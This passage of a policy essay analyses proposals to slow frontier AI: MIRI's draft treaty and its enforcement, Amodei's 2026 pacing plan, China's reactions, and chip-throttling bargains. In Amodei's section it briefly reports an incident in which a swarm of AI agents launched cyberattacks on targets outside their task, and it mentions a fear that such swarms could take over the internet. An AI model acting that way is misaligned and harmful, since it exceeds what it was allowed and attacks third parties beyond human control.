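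The two powers would also receive all the information. If India joined, its chip register would go to Beijing as well as Washington, and India would have no matching right to see China's. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and would have to give the Technical Body copies of the model on request. Under Article XIII, members will not gain access to other countries' models, but under Article X, the Technical Body will withhold nothing from the two powers. The draft does not specify which rule would apply to the copies.

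MIRI gives practical reasons for a small council. A halt cannot work without the United States and China, and each would insist on checking the other for itself. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others did, a third might catch up within a couple of years. Two governments can also change a threshold faster than 190 can, which matters if somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train models. The two would pay the whole regular budget.

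These reasons are a better case for giving both powers an important role than for letting them alone make the decisions. In the book's companion draft, every member has one vote in a general conference. The council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The agency's staff would normally keep information about declared training runs to themselves. Such a council might be slower, but the draft also lets the head of the agency change a threshold immediately for 30 days, which would preserve much of the speed.

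### States outside the coalition

Members normally could not sell AI chips to a country that refused to join, and they would need permission to sell it other fairly modern chips, including those in phones and ordinary computers. MIRI adds import bans on the country's AI services, limits on its supply of raw materials, and sabotage of prohibited projects. As a last resort, Article XII allows cyberattacks and military strikes, against members as well as outsiders.

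MIRI's reason is that if one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a single country outside the treaty could undo the sacrifices of all the others. MIRI also fears that researchers would move to such countries and that companies there would undercut more careful competitors. It wants to attract members too, by offering access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses, along with technical help and shared costs for poorer countries. But these offers are in MIRI's commentary, and the treaty text gives no country a right to a particular amount of computing power or money. China and India held out for firmer promises before joining the Montreal Protocol.

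Suppose Brazil stayed out of the treaty and used 2×10^24 FLOP to train a model for its courts and hospitals. That is less than DeepSeek-V3 used and a tenth of what GPT-4 used. Article II still requires members to assume that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, the United States or China could attack the data centre. The council would review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the attacker could block a ruling against itself. American and Chinese companies could meanwhile sell Brazil access to much larger models.

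To Brazil, this would look much like a cartel, with existing suppliers using force to keep out a new one. The comparison is imperfect because the suppliers would still compete with each other and Brazil could use open-weight models for free. But Brazil's complaint would be stronger than non-nuclear states' complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not authorise members to bomb a country that never signed it. MIRI justifies the use of force by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one.

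MIRI could reply that Brazil should join and ask for an exemption, since the draft allows larger training runs for purposes such as medicine. But Brazil would need both powers' consent for the exemption, and would have no vote on when the danger had passed. MIRI could also argue that Brazilians would die along with everyone else if the halt failed. This argument resembles Coe and Vaynman's account of why most states accepted nuclear controls led by the superpowers, but it would persuade only governments that already share MIRI's estimate of the risk. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet.

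Many governments may care more about access to AI than about extinction. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, observes that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what conditions. The draft treaty leaves both decisions to the models' owners.

Leaving the treaty would be nearly as hard as staying out of it. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The same rule covers the United States and China, but no coalition could easily enforce it against either of them.

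A few smaller countries would have more bargaining power than Brazil because the coalition could not control the chip supply without them. The Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines, South Korea much of the memory, and Taiwan most of the advanced chips. Taiwan's position would be especially difficult. MIRI suggests that it accept inspection without signing, as it does for its nuclear plants, but this would put its most important industry under an organisation in which Beijing had a veto and Taipei had no seat.

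### Which complaints the draft answers

The draft answers the three complaints in the cartel charge, about exemption, inspection and the gap, much better for China than for other countries.

| Clause | Complaint | Does it answer China? | Does it answer a third state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limits on new training | Exemption | Yes | Yes |
| Two-member council with vetoes | Exemption | Yes, China has the same powers as the United States | No, two members control the rules |
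| Monitoring of large clusters | Inspection | Mostly, apart from sensitive sites | Partly, but it must rely on the two powers |
| Challenge inspections | Inspection | Weakly, since either power can block one | No, it can be overruled by either power |
| Low ceiling on new training | Gap | Partly, since extra chips matter less | Partly, for the same reason |
| Continued use of existing models | Gap | No | No, and its gap is usually wider |
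| Limits on chip research and equipment | Gap | No, they may block China's attempt to catch up | No |
| Denial of chips to non-members | Gap | Does not affect China as a member | No, it widens the gap for those outside |

China might accept this bargain even though it preserves part of the American lead. The gap between American and Chinese models is small, and China would gain a veto over the rules of the whole field, which it could hardly get any other way. Chipmaking would be the harder issue, because a country that depends on foreign chipmaking machines could remain dependent for decades.

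The easiest way to improve the offer would be to share access to existing models. MIRI already considers it acceptable to run these models under monitoring, so a treaty could require their owners to serve every member on equal terms without allowing anyone to train a more dangerous one. The owners could keep the weights on their own computers. This would not give China or Brazil the ability to build such models, and an owner could still cut off service in a crisis, but the other members could use part of what the leaders keep.

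## The 2026 American calls to slow AI and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies called for slower development of frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. The plan offered China much less than the MIRI draft would. Under the plan, American companies would slow down together and admit outside evaluators, while Washington would keep advanced chips from China to widen the American lead. Chinese state media responded with the cartel charge almost immediately.

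### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

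He proposes pacing, which is much milder than a halt. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

| Step | Who takes part | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each leading AI company | Give an outside team continuing access, much like an employee's |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress |
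| Global coordination | Democracies and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible, given how hard it is to verify compliance |

The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. By November it had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

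In setting out the steps, Amodei names only one evaluator, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and he gives foreign inspectors no role. METR's staff may well see more of Anthropic than IAEA inspectors see of an American reactor. But if the Chinese government wanted to know whether Anthropic had slowed down, it would have to trust an American organisation that Anthropic had let in voluntarily.

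Coordination among the companies could make them a cartel in the ordinary legal sense, since competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In the Carnegie Endowment's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

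American critics made the cartel charge too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

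### Why the plan keeps chips from China

Amodei promises that pacing can work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His argument limits how far American companies may slow down. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

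Epoch AI estimates that American companies lead by seven months, which gives them little time to slow down. Suppose they would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months and Chinese companies in 19. If the Americans took an extra year, they would get there in month 24, five months after the Chinese. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, so either China must slow down as well or the American lead must grow.

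Amodei's plan relies heavily on widening America's lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. If the measures worked, he expected them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily Online, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

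The chip controls are older than the call for pacing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to October 2022, when Washington introduced sweeping export rules as part of an effort to slow China's progress. In a May 2026 paper, four months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and credited export controls with defending their lead in computing power. Pacing thus gave Anthropic another reason to support a policy it already favored.

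The plan is coherent if China will not cooperate, because the further China falls behind, the longer American companies can spend on safety without losing first place. But it would leave China worse off than under a freeze, since the United States would keep advancing and try to widen the gap.

The November sequel keeps this arrangement. Amodei restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He says that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. His proposed American law would require embedded evaluators and set a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, duties that the September plan had left voluntary for American companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei backs three chip bills (Match, AI Overwatch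 and Chip Security) and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### What Chinese officials said

The foreign ministry answered on Monday 14 September, two days after the first essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The published reply did not mention limits, inspectors or the American lead.

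Guo was milder the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he says the speed of AI development makes it important to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI under control. He wants the United Nations to be the main channel, and says no country or company can find effective solutions alone. Chinese authorities had just published a third version of their AI safety framework. The head of China's Ministry of State Security, its main intelligence agency, had also called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

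Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, says Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down. That goes a little further than Guo, who attacked the way Americans had made the case but not the idea itself.

Some reports added a harsher official reply. Stan wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry was apparently talking about something else, because Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry's spokesperson had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before Amodei published.

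That statement concerned distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The ministry replied that developers everywhere use the technique, including American ones that had distilled Chinese models, and that Washington wanted to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. In Xinhua's longer Chinese text, the spokesperson also attacked American companies for user agreements that broadly exclude customers by region. The ministry accused Washington of tying the interests of a few companies to national security.

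This is the closest either ministry came to the cartel charge, and it was about access to chips, data and models. The spokesperson also said that China would discuss AI with the United States on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

### What the newspapers and experts said

The more direct accusations came from people who do not speak for the government. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times then published several articles quoting Chinese analysts, and People's Daily Online reprinted at least one.

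| September 2026 | Who | Speaks for the government? | Subject | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | Commerce ministry | Yes | Distillation | Washington wants a monopoly on computing power |
| 13th | Global Times editorial | No, but the state runs the newspaper | Amodei's essay | The plan is meant to contain China |
| 14th | Foreign ministry | Yes | The calls to slow down | Fear-mongering harms cooperation |
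| 14th to 18th | Analysts in the Global Times | No | The calls to slow down | American companies want to protect their lead |
| 15th | Foreign ministry | Yes | The calls to slow down | AI needs safeguards, mainly through the United Nations |

The Chinese state probably approved of what its newspaper printed, so the articles are some guide to official thinking. But the government can drop a telecom analyst's opinion without consequence, so that opinion is a poor guide to what Chinese diplomats would insist on in a negotiation.

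There is also private suspicion of the American companies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in China. Liu does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thinks everyone should have it cheaply and openly. He also says he would gain nothing by slowing his own work, because other companies would develop their models anyway. An inspected limit on everyone would address his worry that other companies would continue, but it would do little about his worry over Anthropic's control if Anthropic had the best model when the limit began.

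### Which complaints equal duties could answer

The analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that American companies want others to slow down while they keep running. Qi quotes him making a different complaint in the same interview, that a company which is ahead and finds it harder to stay there will "want everyone else to slow down".

If the objection is that American companies are not slowing down, equal duties and inspections are a good answer. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that the companies meant to slow down. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from one supplier, $45 billion from another and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. These contracts are weaker evidence than the newspaper suggests, since pacing allows companies to keep training, and they also need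 chips to serve customers. But in September the companies had published no limit that outsiders could judge them by. A treaty that set a numerical limit and put Chinese inspectors in American data centres would let Beijing check whether they were slowing down. Ma's other point would still stand, however, because a rule that slowed Anthropic and DeepSeek equally would leave Anthropic ahead.

Equal rules could even make it harder for newer companies to compete. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the Global Times that safety tests and outside audits raise costs that established companies can absorb but later entrants cannot. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, said that the front-runners were turning a temporary lead into lasting barriers. These objections apply to small American companies too. Governments could reduce the problem by exempting small developers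 or paying for their audits, much as the Multilateral Fund paid for poorer countries to give up CFCs.

Chip restrictions are a further difficulty. Xiang Ligang, another analyst, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research group, was more neutral in comments to the Associated Press, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also kept frontier computing power from China.

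### A refusal of unequal terms

The Chinese reaction in September is weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to identical limits and inspections, because nobody had proposed them. Amodei wanted China under similar restrictions on the pace of development, according to the Global Times, but he also wanted the chip controls to continue. A government that cared only about fairness would have objected to that combination, and so would one determined never to accept limits.

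Amodei also runs a company, so he could not have promised Beijing anything on Washington's behalf. President Trump played down the calls for government action the day after the essay appeared, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials therefore had no offer from the US government to respond to.

The reaction does show which objections critics could readily raise. Ma's remark about the front-runner suggests that if Washington gave up its exemption, some Chinese commentators would object instead to the gap between those ahead and those behind, as India did over nuclear tests. China's refusal to share nuclear limits while it had far fewer warheads is better evidence of this, because it came from a government official and concerned a real American invitation.

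Leicht and Singer expect more flexibility. Singer thinks China's reaction probably reflects its current relations with the United States and may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Guo's second answer fits this view, since he mentioned the danger of losing control without being hostile. But a government would find it harder to let foreigners into its data centres than to acknowledge a danger.

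### Goldstein and Salib on permanent second place

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, describes the exchange, in which Washington would not throttle Chinese AI if China agreed to slow down. The obvious way to throttle it is to restrict China's access to chips.

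The kind of limit determines whether a deal would make second place permanent. Suppose the American companies are ahead by seven months of progress at the normal speed.

| Identical rule for both countries | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Both may advance at half speed | It stays at seven months' progress for as long as the rule lasts |
| Neither may pass a ceiling that starts at the American level and rises at a quarter of normal speed | It closes after about nine months, if China can continue at normal speed |

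In the second case, China has made t months' worth of progress after t months, while the ceiling stands at 7 + t/4, so China reaches the ceiling after about 9.3 months. Amodei's language of pace and speed limits suggests the first rule, which would keep the gap between the two countries fixed while allowing their models to improve. The rising ceiling would slow the frontier just as surely and would let China catch up. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and China would need enough chips to keep advancing at normal speed. Washington seems unlikely to accept this while it treats the lead as essential to national security.

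The threat to throttle China's chip supply is an attempt to get a deal without giving China parity, by making Beijing prefer slowing down in second place to racing with fewer chips. Governments have joined treaties under similar pressure before. The trade measures in the Montreal Protocol helped persuade China to join, although only in combination with money.

An obvious objection to threatening China with tighter chip controls is that the United States has already carried out much of that threat, and China has kept close behind the American frontier despite four years of controls. Further restrictions would have to hurt much more than the existing ones. Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it would lift or suspend them after a deal. Chinese negotiators have a precedent for doubting such promises, because the Australia Group's controls on chemical exports stayed in place after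 the treaty that many expected to end them took effect. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the controls, which would leave China with little to gain by agreeing.

Threats might also provoke the response they are meant to prevent. Lee says each country wants to stop the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it. If the Chinese government expected throttling, it would have more reason to build its own chip industry and less to depend on American goodwill. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought an American lead was about to become permanent. This is speculative, but the danger would be greatest if throttling worked.

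*America First*, an essay on Substack, questions whether the deal is needed. It starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and considers whether the United States could slow down alone. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, they would slow down when the Americans did, and the United States could slow down for more than seven months before losing a seven-month lead. But China's recent progress makes it risky to rely on this for long. Slowing down alone would also avoid the inspection problem, since Americans would only have to check their own companies.

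Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that Washington and Beijing cap the electric power of new data centres, which would be simpler than limiting training. Both governments could check a large site's power supply without reading anyone's code. If each country could add the same amount, the ratio between their totals would shrink, though the absolute gap would not. But inefficient chips do less computing per gigawatt, so China would get less computing under the same cap as long as it could not buy the best chips.

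### What the governments did

Washington resisted binding rules in September for much the same reason Amodei gave for keeping the lead. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they built but also thought staying ahead was important. The American government was in no position to offer China identical limits while it refused to impose them on its own companies.

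The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty from Xi Jinping's visit later that month, but it urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. The visit led to steps towards an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline would treat both governments equally, but it would not limit what anyone may build, and each government would decide what to report.

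In November, Amodei also reported that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. That moved the American government closer to accepting inspection of American laboratories. As he describes it, however, the accord recommends evaluators but gives neither China nor an international agency a right to enter. The Shenzhen summit that month added no limits or inspections.

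In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace AI development through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

These proposals still centre on the two leading countries. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the power to certify or restrict dangerous systems. This is closer to what Guo said he wanted than anything Washington has proposed. As a small practical test, the United States could invite Chinese experts to help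 design the inspections and include an American laboratory among the first sites.
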